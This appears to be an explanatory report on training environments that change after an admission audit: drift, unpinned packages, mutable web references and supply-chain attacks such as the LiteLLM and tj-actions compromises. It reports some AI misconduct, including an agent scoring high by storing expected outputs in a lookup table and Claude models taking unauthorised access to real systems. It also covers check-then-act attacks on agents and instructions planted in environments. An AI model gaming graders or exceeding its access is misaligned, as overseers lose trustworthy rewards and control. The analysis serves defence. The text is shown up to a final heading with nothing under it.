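# Training environments that change after passing an audit

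## What does an audit of a training environment certify?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, developers package each task with the software and data the model acts on and the scoring program, called the grader. This package is called an environment. Someone usually inspects an environment before a developer admits it to training, but the inspection covers the environment only as it was that day. Many environments install software from the internet, download files, read the clock or keep records between attempts, so weeks later the model may train in an environment that behaves differently from the one the inspector approved.

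### How a model learns from an environment

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give a software repository with a bug as a typical case. The task starts from one saved version of the code with failing tests, the model edits the code, and the grader runs the tests.

In an invented task of this kind, a repository holds a small Python library for invoices, and its due-date function gives wrong answers for invoices dated the last day of a month. Twelve tests cover the library, and three of them fail. The model is told to fix the function and works inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system, where it can read files, run commands and edit code. When it stops, the grader runs the twelve tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt, from start to reward, is called a rollout. *INTELLECT-3*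 (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes similar real environments, in which the model gets at most 200 turns to fix an issue in a GitHub project and the grader then runs the project's tests to check whether the right ones have gone from failing to passing.

The training software then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. GRPO, one common algorithm, does this by comparing several rollouts of the same task. Suppose the model attempts the invoice task eight times and succeeds twice, so the mean reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, the software subtracts that mean from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every difference is zero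 and the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose that after the inspection one test starts to reject repairs that use a certain library call, though the call is sound, and that one of the two successful rollouts uses it. Its reward falls to 0, the mean falls to 0.125, and this correct repair now carries a weight of −0.125, so training discourages it. Had the test broken for every rollout, all eight rewards would have been zero and there would have been no update. That would have wasted money, but the model would have learned nothing false. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson in *Avalon-M1* from training teams of agents across 147 environments. They write that engineers can retry or drop a session that crashed, but a false zero enters training as a real outcome, and such zeros bias learning because they correlate with what the model did. Senghaas and colleagues discard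 the model's output whenever the container fails during a coding task. That rule would not help in the invoice example, because the container does not fail.

### Who builds environments, and what auditors inspect

AI laboratories build some environments themselves. Barber and Denain found that others come from a growing number of specialised startups and from data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Their interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Training on a task can cost more than buying it, and Barber and Denain cite the company Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task. Environments also come from open registries such as Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, where outside contributors publish them as installable Python packages. Senghaas and colleagues trained their model on environments from this hub.

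The developer who audits an environment often has no control over the people and servers that run it. Suppliers also change owners. SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) covers one such acquisition, in July 2026. One environment can also be used in several training runs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes reports that Chinese laboratories buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those products have already proved useful.

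An admission audit is the inspection an environment passes before the developer allows it into training. Practice varies, but auditors generally look at the code, the grader and a sample of rollouts. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Their paper, *Benchmarks as Software*, divides the code for a task into the instruction, the container image, a known-correct solution (the reference solution), the tests, and the limits on time, memory and processors. Their routine check rebuilds the container and runs the reference solution, which should pass. In the invoice task, the reference solution would be the library author's own repair.

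A grader that accepts the right answer may also accept wrong ones, so auditors also try to cheat it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms exploits on one benchmark by running them, while other audits rely on a language model's verdict or on people. It also cites an audit in which agents attacked 1,968 terminal tasks and found that 323 could be cheated.

Rollouts show what the environment does when a model works in it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a developer that checks the transcripts with automatic rules and language-model judges, then excludes confirmed cheating from the training data. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), one agent builds each environment and a second audits it. The auditing agent is told to treat the builder as an adversary and to distrust its comments and any unverified screenshot. People still do some of this work. Axios' *Anthropic paused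 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and that some stayed paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

Auditors can't read every environment or rollout, so they spot-check a random sample. They are more likely to catch a fault if the sample is larger or the fault is more common.

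Audits also miss faults that they could have caught. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch, then again every one to three days during the run, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Much of what they fixed had probably been there from the start. Sixty environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, often through feedback text or error messages. In a task that called for a C compiler, an agent stored the expected outputs in a lookup table and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest attempt. They conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training. A more careful audit could have caught the lookup table, but no audit can catch a change made after it. It can be hard to tell from the reward alone whether the audit missed a fault or the environment changed later.

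### One reading of a function with five inputs

It helps to write an environment's behaviour as a function:

b = B(F, D, W, t, s)

Here b is a rule that determines, for any series of actions by the model, what the model observes and what reward it earns. Where the grader involves chance, b gives the probabilities. The five inputs are the environment's files F, its installed dependencies D, the outside content W that it reads, the clock t, and any stored count or state s that persists between rollouts. The invoice task can depend on all five.

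| Input | In the invoice task | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| F, own files | The library, the tests, the set-up script and the grader | The supplier ships a revised copy |
| D, installed dependencies | A date-handling package, which the set-up script installs in its newest version | The package's maintainers publish a release |
| W, outside content | A table of public holidays, which the tests download | The owner of the site edits or removes it |
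| t, the clock | A test that compares a due date with today's date | Time passes |
| s, stored state | A folder of earlier test results, which all rollouts share | Each rollout adds to it |

Suppose an auditor builds this environment on 2 March and reads twenty rollouts that afternoon, when the inputs are x₀. The auditor learns what B(x₀) does for twenty series of actions. The rollouts provide twenty samples of the model's behavior but only roughly one sample of the inputs. Reading two hundred rollouts that afternoon would reveal more about the grader's weak points, but almost nothing about how the environment will behave in April.

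Training then runs many rollouts, each at its own setting xᵢ. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 containers at once for their coding tasks, and each audit round in *Avalon-M1* covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Spread evenly over 147 environments, that is roughly 70 to 700 sessions per environment every one to three days. Their longest episodes lasted more than five hours, so a rollout can start at one setting and finish at another.

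An altered rollout is one whose observations or reward differ from what the audited environment would have given. A rollout with actions aᵢ is altered when B(xᵢ) and B(x₀) give different results for aᵢ. A moved input does not always alter a rollout. If the maintainers of the date package change one function, only rollouts whose code calls that function can be altered. Adding a row for next year to the holiday table does not change the due date of an invoice from last spring.

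The audit would still hold if xᵢ equalled x₀, but the two always differ at least in the time. The developer therefore also has to assume that B stays the same despite any changes in the inputs since the audit. This assumption is reasonable for a task such as sorting a list, with no downloads and no memory between rollouts, but it is false in several places for the invoice task. An auditor would discover that only by checking, for instance by reading the set-up script for downloads or running the tests under a different date. Without the assumption, the audit certifies only that on 2 March, with those files, packages, web pages and stored results, the environment behaved acceptably in the twenty rollouts that someone read. To certify more, a developer can keep the inputs the same, for example by fixing the exact version of each package (called pinning), or repeat the audit later.

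### Time of check and time of use

In computer security, this weakness has long been called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. It arises when a program checks a condition and then acts on the result, but the condition changes in between.

The textbook case comes from the Unix file system. A program that runs with administrator rights needs to write to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first calls a function named access, which confirms that the user may write to the file. Before the program calls open, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link, a pointer under the same name that leads to the system's password file. The program then opens the link and, with its administrator rights, writes to a file the user has no permission to change. The check was correct when it ran, but it was tied to the file's name, and that name led to a different file by the time the program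 opened it.

In 2004 Drew Dean and Alan Hu published a proof that no portable, deterministic technique avoids this race as long as a program relies on those two calls. A program can instead skip the separate check and try to open the file with only the user's own limited rights, so that the operating system tests the permission and opens the file in one step.

The parallel with training is close. The audit corresponds to the `access` call, the training run to the `open` call, and the file name to a reference such as a web address or "the newest version". The main difference is the length of the gap. The Unix attacker must act between two consecutive calls, while someone who wants to alter an environment may have weeks.

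Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to language-model agents, which also check something with one tool call and act on it with a later one. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, starts from 97 tasks in an existing test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. They removed the tasks designed for a different kind of attack and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then checked by hand whether, in each task's correct sequence of calls, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call assumes is unchanged. This happens in 56 of the 66 tasks, which leaves an opening for an attack but does not show that an attack would succeed.

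Their three defences, tested on agents running GPT-4o, had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to discourage check-then-act plans only cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, which judged pairs of tools from their descriptions, caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tool calls into one worked much better, and shortened the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, too few to say much about how well the combination works, and GPT-4o is now an old model. There is firmer evidence that the pattern is common in ordinary office tasks. Like the Unix repair, fusing calls shrinks the gap between the check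 and the action instead of improving the check. An admission audit can't be fused with training in this way, because the audit takes an afternoon of reading and the training run lasts for weeks.

### Drift and deliberate change

Lilienthal and Hong's definition covers a change made by "an adversary (or external process)", and a definition for training environments should be equally broad. Drift is a change in an environment's behaviour after the audit that nobody intended, although somebody may well have intended the event that caused it. For example, the maintainers of the date package meant to publish a new release, but didn't know that an invoice task existed whose grader the release would break. Buchanan and colleagues use "task drift" in much this sense, for tasks that change after release because packages, public interfaces or web content changed.

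A deliberate change to an environment's behavior might come from an intruder, a dishonest supplier, or an engineer making a repair. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article on the finances of the supplier Mercor, mentions a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and reports that Meta suspended its work with the company over the security incident. An attack on a supplier doesn't necessarily touch any environment, but it may bring an intruder close to the files. Repairs can also change what an auditor has checked. Each of the 305 fixes in *Avalon-M1* replaced code that an auditor might already have approved, and Zarov and colleagues warn that such hardening has false positives, including blocks on honest work.

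All of these void the certificate for the same reason. The audit established what B does at x₀, and whether that holds at xᵢ depends on what changed between the two settings, not on why someone changed it. If the holiday table loses a row, the grader marks the same correct repair as wrong whether a clerk deleted the row by mistake or a saboteur deleted it on purpose.

Deliberate changes can be much harder to find than accidental drift. Drift happens regardless of the audit schedule, and it often breaks something visible, such as the reference solution. Someone who alters an environment on purpose can wait until the audit is over, make sure the reference solution still passes, and confine the change to rollouts that nobody is likely to read.

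## How often do environments change after they have been checked?

Laboratories don't appear to have published how often their private training environments change. The best available figures come from public benchmarks, because benchmark tasks have the same parts as training environments and outside users complain when a task stops working. The most careful count covers Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of 89 command-line tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired. About one task in seven had drifted within roughly six months of release.

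### Terminal-Bench 2.0 after six months

Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced Terminal-Bench 2.0 on 7 November 2025. They were unhappy with how version 1.0 had been checked, and users had found several faulty tasks in it. One of these, download-youtube, was unreliable because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. For version 2.0, people and language models reviewed the tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat the graders. Within months, the project's issue trackers nonetheless held more than 50 open reports of defects.

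Buchanan and colleagues then audited all 89 tasks. They distinguished task drift, which covers changes to web content and packages, from two other faults. In a mismatch, the grader enforces a requirement that isn't in the instructions, or fails to enforce one that is. In a resource problem, the memory, time or system set-up is too restrictive for a valid solution to run reliably. A task can have more than one fault.

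Three language-model agents first sorted the tasks. One gathered each task's files, records of earlier attempts and user reports. The second used this evidence to label the task and propose a repair. The third ran the reference solution and challenged the label. Human maintainers then decided what to change. The researchers had the third agent run the solution because reading alone had not found drift reliably in a pilot. Reading can miss drift because a line that installs a package looks the same before and after the package changes.

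Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 agreed well on the main label, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For cheaper models, kappa on the drift label was only 0.21 to 0.41. The researchers therefore relied on running the reference solution to detect drift. The agents had flagged 20 of the 28 tasks on the final list of repairs, along with 15 that the maintainers left off.

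Of the 28 repaired tasks, 12 had drifted, which is 43% of the repairs and 13% of the benchmark. Sixteen had a mismatch and 8 had a resource problem, and some tasks had more than one of these problems. Half of the 28 were newly discovered, and the rest had already come up in an earlier audit by the Chinese company Z.ai or in public reports.

Terminal-Bench (2026), a release note dated 6 May 2026, gives a lower count of nine tasks, or 10% of the benchmark, whose outside dependencies had changed. In the later paper, one task can have several labels, which may explain the difference. The maintainers had pinned the tasks' pre-built container images, but the release note explains that the tasks have internet access, so anything they download while running can still change. The 13% is therefore a rate for environments whose maintainers had already taken some steps to prevent changes.

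### What changed, and what it did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the benchmark before and after the repairs. The table gives their average pass rates on the twelve tasks that had drifted.

| Drifted task | Parts repaired | Also a mismatch? | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mteb-retrieve | Instructions, container | Yes | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| adaptive-rejection-sampler | Instructions, reference solution | Yes | 31.7% | 58.3% |
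| mteb-leaderboard | Instructions, container, memory limit | Yes | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| build-pmars | Instructions, tests | Yes | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| extract-moves-from-video | Instructions, container | No | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| rstan-to-pystan | Reference solution | No | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| mcmc-sampling-stan | Tests | No | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| financial-document-processor | Reference solution | No | 61.7% | 56.7% |
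| make-doom-for-mips | Reference solution | No | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| protein-assembly | Container, reference solution | No | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| build-pov-ray | Reference solution | No | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | No | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The paper gives its fullest explanation of a failure for overfull-hbox, an environment named after a warning in the typesetting program LaTeX about a line that runs past the margin. The environment no longer built correctly, so the grader had no correct answer to compare against and passed work that the repaired version rejects. If the repair accounts for the whole fall in the pass rate, nearly a third of the earlier passes were undeserved, and training would have reinforced each of them.

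The largest rises are harder to attribute to drift. The two tasks that gained more than 25 points, mteb-retrieve and adaptive-rejection-sampler, also had a mismatch, and correcting the instructions may explain most of their gains. Among the eight tasks with drift alone, the pass rate rose in one, stayed the same in one and fell in six, and the average fell from 45% to 40%. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. Still, there is no sign in these figures that drift had mainly been making tasks harder.

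The repairs suggest that the number of drifted environments is a poor guide to the number of altered rollouts. In five tasks, the researchers repaired only the reference solution, and in four of those the pass rate changed by less than seven points. A reference solution is a fixed script, so it fails if a package it needs has disappeared, but a model can read the error message and install another version. Many rollouts may therefore earn the same reward as before, even though the outside world has changed. A count of drifted environments includes some where the change hardly mattered, along with overfull-hbox, where it probably corrupted many rewards.

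### A second list of the same tasks

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) independently reports problems with the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Poolside had to repair it before measuring its coding models. In nine tasks, it fixed what it calls dependency drift, where a task's dependencies no longer matched what the original build expected, which broke the build or the tests.

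Only four of the nine tasks (build-pmars, mteb-leaderboard, mteb-retrieve and rstan-to-pystan) are among Buchanan and colleagues' twelve. Both teams repaired two more but disagreed about the fault. Buchanan and colleagues gave crack-7z-hash more time and memory and changed the tests in hf-model-inference, but labelled neither as drift. The remaining three (dna-assembly, dna-insert and kv-store-grpc) are not among their 28 repairs.

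The two teams were looking for slightly different things. Poolside's definition covers dependencies, so a changed web page might not count. Poolside also wanted correct scores for its models, and a broken reference solution doesn't lower a model's score. For four of the eight drifted tasks missing from Poolside's list, Buchanan and colleagues repaired only the reference solution. Poolside also used a different set-up, running the tasks on its own container platform with a three-hour limit and 32 processors, which would hide some failures and expose others.

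Together the lists contain 17 different tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, and the small overlap suggests that both are incomplete. Buchanan and colleagues found 12 drifted tasks, including four of Poolside's nine. If they found the same share of all drifted tasks, there would be about 27 in total (12 ÷ 4/9). That calculation assumes that the teams searched independently and for the same fault. Neither assumption is quite true, so 27 is not a reliable estimate, but it is a reason to distrust the lower figures.

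Poolside also copied the outside dependencies of seven other tasks into its own storage and built a fixed version of uv, a tool that installs Python packages, into every image. This greatly reduced failures caused by rate limits, which cap the number of requests an outside registry will accept. None of the seven tasks is on either list of drifted tasks, and these failures can happen even if nothing on the registry has changed. An auditor who builds a task once will probably never reach a rate limit, but a developer who starts thousands of containers may well reach one. Counting these seven, 24 of the 89 tasks (27%) needed attention because of something outside the environment.

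The rate seems to be much lower for tasks that fetch less from the internet. Poolside also repaired SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks built from real GitHub issues. It lists twelve repaired tasks, or 2.4%, not all of which had drifted. Eight belong to one project, whose tests contact the same public website, and a ninth failed because a web page had begun to refuse access. Terminal-Bench tasks often require the model to install or build software, whereas SWE-bench tasks mostly run a project's existing tests in a prepared container. This is probably the main reason for the gap, though Poolside may also have searched one benchmark harder than the other. Either way, a developer can't assume that the 13% applies to a set of environments with a different mix of tasks.

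### From benchmarks to training sets

Benchmark figures are relevant to training because developers use the same infrastructure for benchmarks and training. Poolside uses one container platform, covering about a million code repositories, to run evaluations, generate synthetic data and compute rewards in reinforcement learning. Its training tasks include shell tasks similar to Terminal-Bench and repository tasks similar to SWE-bench.

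Poolside's admission check for repository tasks is also a version of the audit described earlier. The known-correct solution must pass the tests and an empty solution must fail them. This check and some quality filters reduce about 236,000 code changes to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks. If 1% of these stopped working in a month, 300 to 600 tasks would need repair, far too many to fix by hand as Poolside did for the benchmarks.

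Ordinary software provides a much larger sample. In *Dockerfile Flakiness*, Shabani, Alian and colleagues (2024) spent nine months following 8,132 projects that each had a Dockerfile, the recipe for building a container image. In around 10% of the projects, the build failed at some point even though nobody had changed the recipe. The causes included broken dependencies and unreachable servers, so some of these failures were temporary.

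To compare the figures, suppose a constant share m of the environments that still work breaks each month. After T months, the share that has broken is 1 − (1 − m)^T. Solving for m gives the last column of the table below. The six months for Terminal-Bench run from its release to the repaired version in May 2026. Some packages may have changed after a task was built but before the release, in which case the true monthly rate is a little lower.

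| Count | Share affected | Period | Monthly rate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted tasks in Terminal-Bench's release note | 9 of 89 (10%) | 6 months | 1.8% |
| Drifted tasks found by Buchanan and colleagues | 12 of 89 (13%) | 6 months | 2.4% |
| Drifted tasks on their list or Poolside's | 17 of 89 (19%) | 6 months | 3.5% |
| Failed container builds found by Shabani and colleagues | About 10% of 8,132 | 9 months | 1.2% |

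These figures are close considering how differently the researchers obtained them, but the Terminal-Bench rows are imprecise. If we treat the 89 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, the true six-month share could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%, allowing only for sampling error.

Even a low rate for one environment adds up over a training set. *Avalon-M1*, described earlier, used 147 environments. At 2.4% a month, three or four of them would break in the first month, and the chance that none would break is about 3%. At the lower rate from container builds, that chance is about 18%. A developer who trains for a month on a set of this size should therefore expect some environments to change, unless they fetch very little.

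The calculation also assumes that environments break independently, and often they don't. Every Terminal-Bench image needed uv, so a bad release of that one tool could have affected all 89 tasks on the same day. *Taming the Drift* (2026) sorts 1,040 cases of Dockerfile drift by cause. Problems with application dependencies and builds account for 65.4% of the cases. Errors involving uv make up 19.3% of all cases, and errors involving npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages, make up 13.7%. These are shares of known failures, so they don't measure how often environments break, and the collection includes causes unrelated to outside packages, such as a full disk. Still, the shares suggest that a training set in which most environments use the same installer will go long periods with few failures and then have many at once.

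### The changes nobody counted

All of these counts start from a visible failure. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) separates three standards for a rebuilt container image, from loosest to strictest: the build finishes, the new image contains the same software at the same versions, and every bit is identical. Shabani and colleagues counted failures of the loosest standard. If someone rebuilds the invoice task in April and receives a newer date package, the build may finish normally but fail both stricter standards. A build log that records only success or failure would not show this, even if the new package changes which repairs pass the tests.

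The Terminal-Bench count has a similar gap. Buchanan and colleagues write that every drift defect breaks the reference solution. This is partly a result of how they looked, because they would seldom have noticed a change that left the reference solution passing. User reports are also biased, since people complain when correct work fails but have little reason to complain about a grader that has become too lenient.

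A random sample with a full manual review would avoid part of this problem, and Buchanan and colleagues came close to one. They applied their method to 34 tasks chosen at random from an 80-task snapshot of another collection, Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. People then reviewed all 34, including those the agents had passed. The agents flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed faults in 12. Some depended on outside state that could change, but the researchers don't count drift separately. The reviewers also found faults the agents had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

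There is also no second measurement to show whether the rate is steady. Terminal-Bench reports in its version 4.0 notes that it fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. It gives reasons such as flakiness, unclear specifications and tasks that every recent model could solve, but it doesn't count drift separately.

Private training environments may break more or less often than these benchmarks. Merrill and Shaw report that several laboratories and data vendors called the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks some of the highest-quality environments they had seen. If that is right, an ordinary purchased environment may break more often, and fewer outsiders will be able to report it. But a developer can train without internet access, which would prevent the kind of drift seen in Terminal-Bench.

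No one appears to have published a count of deliberate changes. Researchers have shown in experiments that instructions planted in an environment can corrupt the training data that agents produce there, but experiments can't measure how often anyone does this in practice. The Mercor attack mentioned earlier isn't a known case of deliberate tampering with an environment either. The absence of known cases is only weak reassurance, because the counts above would miss sabotage that left the build and the reference solution working.

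## How do remote files and updated dependencies change an approved environment?

Many environments refer to content that other people store, using a web address, a package name or a version label. Such a name is a mutable reference if the content behind it can change while the name stays the same. An approved environment can change this way through downloaded files, installed packages, labels in code repositories, and environments or tools that run on the supplier's servers.

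### Files at a web address

The tests in the invoice task download a table of public holidays each time they run. The auditor saw the address in the test code and may have opened the table. Suppose the site's owner accidentally deletes Easter Monday while editing the table in April. The test now expects a due date one working day too early, so it rejects a repair that correctly skips the holiday. Anyone who steals the owner's password can also change the table. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone who buys it can publish a new table at the old address.

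*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how datasets for training image models can change after their maintainers collect them. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, because sharing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. The maintainer visits an address and records the caption, but a user who visits the same address later may receive a different image with the old caption. The paper calls the deliberate version split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user get different views of one address. An attacker who owns the domain controls every later download from it, so they don't have to guess when someone will download the dataset.

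*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* measured the cost of an attack by checking which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, and PubFig, from 2010, had 6.48% of its images on expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

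An attacker can change a model with far fewer images than that. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests and answered each one with a "not found" error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

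"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had bought a domain in order to change a dataset's images. In CC3M, a dataset from 2018, a domain speculator had bought one of the domains that hosted the images and answered every image request with an advertisement. The speculator probably had no interest in the dataset, but anyone who downloaded it after that received the advertisement with the old captions.

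Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a digest of every image. A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, so a user can discard any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets now publish digests, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional digest check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) came without digests. Digests also help only if download scripts check them. PubFig and FaceScrub both had digests, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

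The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images that CC3M listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. If the rate was constant over those five years, about 1.8% of the addresses stopped returning the original file each month. That is within the range of monthly rates for Terminal-Bench and container builds, but many of the changed images were probably the same picture at another size or in another format. Similarly, an environment that reads a holiday table might receive a new file that lists the same dates in a different order, which would not change any rollout.

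An environment is an easier target than an image dataset in one respect. Whoever controls the holiday table can affect every rollout of the invoice task, while the owner of one lapsed domain controls only a tiny part of LAION-400M. But the addresses in LAION-400M are public, whereas an outsider who wants to attack a private environment first has to find out which addresses it reads.

Some websites, such as Wikipedia, let anyone edit their pages. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but Carlini and colleagues found that roughly 35% of reversions took more than half an hour. A rollout that loads the live article before the reversion gets the vandalised text. Saved copies can contain vandalism too. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the copying process would reach a given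 article. They estimated that an attacker who timed each edit just before that moment could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in the published copy, where it would remain after editors had corrected the live page. A developer who saves outside content for an environment therefore needs to audit the saved copy as well as the original page.

### Packages without an exact version

The invoice task's set-up script installs a date-handling package but doesn't specify a version. On 2 March the installer chose version 2.8, the newest at the time, and the auditor saw the tests run with it. In April the package's maintainers published version 2.9, which the script now installs instead. Anyone who steals the maintainers' publishing credentials could also change what the script installs by publishing a new version.

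Stating a version for the date package doesn't fully solve the problem, because that package needs other packages. Suppose it needs a time-zone package and accepts any version from 1.0 upwards. The installer will normally choose the newest version, so the maintainers of the time-zone package can also change the environment. The auditor may never have seen that package's name, because it isn't in the environment's own files.

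It also matters when packages are installed. If the developer installs them all while building the container image, every rollout that starts from that image gets the same versions until someone rebuilds it. Senghaas and colleagues keep more than 20,000 images with repositories already installed for their software engineering tasks. If each rollout installs its own packages, a new release can give rollouts in the same group different versions. Suppose four rollouts of the invoice task start before version 2.9 is released and four start after, and version 2.9 makes every repair fail. Two of the first four succeed, so the mean reward across all eight is 0.25. The training software reinforces those two repairs and discourages the other six, including any correct repairs among the last four. This mostly adds noise, because a rollout's start time is unrelated to the quality of its repair. The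 harm is greater if version 2.9 rejects only certain correct repairs, as in the earlier example of the library call.

An environment on an open registry is a package that can change. Senghaas and colleagues write that a developer can push an environment to the Environments Hub and use it in training immediately, without changing the training code. They describe the dependencies of these environments as "pinnable", so an author can fix the versions but may not have done so. They don't say which version of an environment a developer gets without naming one. Python installers normally choose the newest. If the hub does the same, an author can replace every file in an environment, including the grader, between two runs of the same training script. A developer should check which version the hub installs by default before training.

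In March 2026, an attacker exploited unpinned installations of LiteLLM on a large scale. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that programs use to send requests to models from different companies. On 24 March, the attacker published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, containing code that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to an outside server. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to the package registry, found that version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs automatically, so the code could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

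LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns anyone who installed the library that day without specifying a version, or built a container image that did. It also warns people who got LiteLLM indirectly, through another package that depends on it, such as an agent framework. The project's official container image was safe because the developers had pinned its dependencies.

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public registry from which installers download most Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the harmful versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 LiteLLM installations in a normal minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations take the newest version. The estimate is rough because it compares one morning with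 a weekly average. LiteLLM reports an exposure of about 40 minutes, but that is hard to reconcile with the download count because it would mean almost 3,000 downloads a minute, far more than the package's normal total.

Until recently, even an exact version number on PyPI could refer to different files over time. A release can consist of several files, for example one for each version of Python, and the installer picks the one that suits the computer. A project could add files to a release of any age. Someone with stolen credentials could therefore have added a harmful file to a three-year-old release, and an environment that specified that release might have installed it. A contributor to the discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* cited this risk in arguing for a limit.

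Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to its post *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). PyPI knows of no attack that exploited the old rule, which allowed later uploads. Some projects had a legitimate use for it, adding support for new versions of Python, but only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI also warns users not to depend on the limit yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed. Making certain that an environment always installs the same files therefore still requires recording each file's digest as well as the version number.

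### Tags and branches that someone moves

Environments also fetch code directly from repositories that use Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a digest, but commits can also have more readable names. A branch, such as "main", follows the newest work, so people expect it to move. A tag, such as "v2", usually marks a release, and people tend to treat it as permanent, but someone with write access can normally point it at a different commit. If the invoice task fetches its test runner at tag v2, the auditor reads the commit v2 points to on 2 March, while later rollouts get whatever commit it points to when they fetch it. Container image tags work in much the same way.

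In March 2025 an attacker tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a proposed change affects. It is a GitHub Action, a ready-made step for the automatic jobs that software projects run on GitHub. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker used a stolen token with write access to add a harmful commit disguised as the work of a bot that the project already used. The project automatically merged requests from that bot, so a genuine request carried the commit into the project. The attacker then pointed the existing tags at the harmful commit.

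NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected tags as v1 to v45.0.7, so even a project that had deliberately stayed on an old release ran the new code. That code copied passwords and keys from the job's memory into its log, and many projects publish their logs. Ecosyste.ms, which reproduces GitHub's advisory, reports more than 23,000 affected repositories. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says the attacker may have got in through another altered Action, reviewdog/action-setup, in which case the attacker used one mutable reference to gain control of another.

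### From a moved tag to a data supplier

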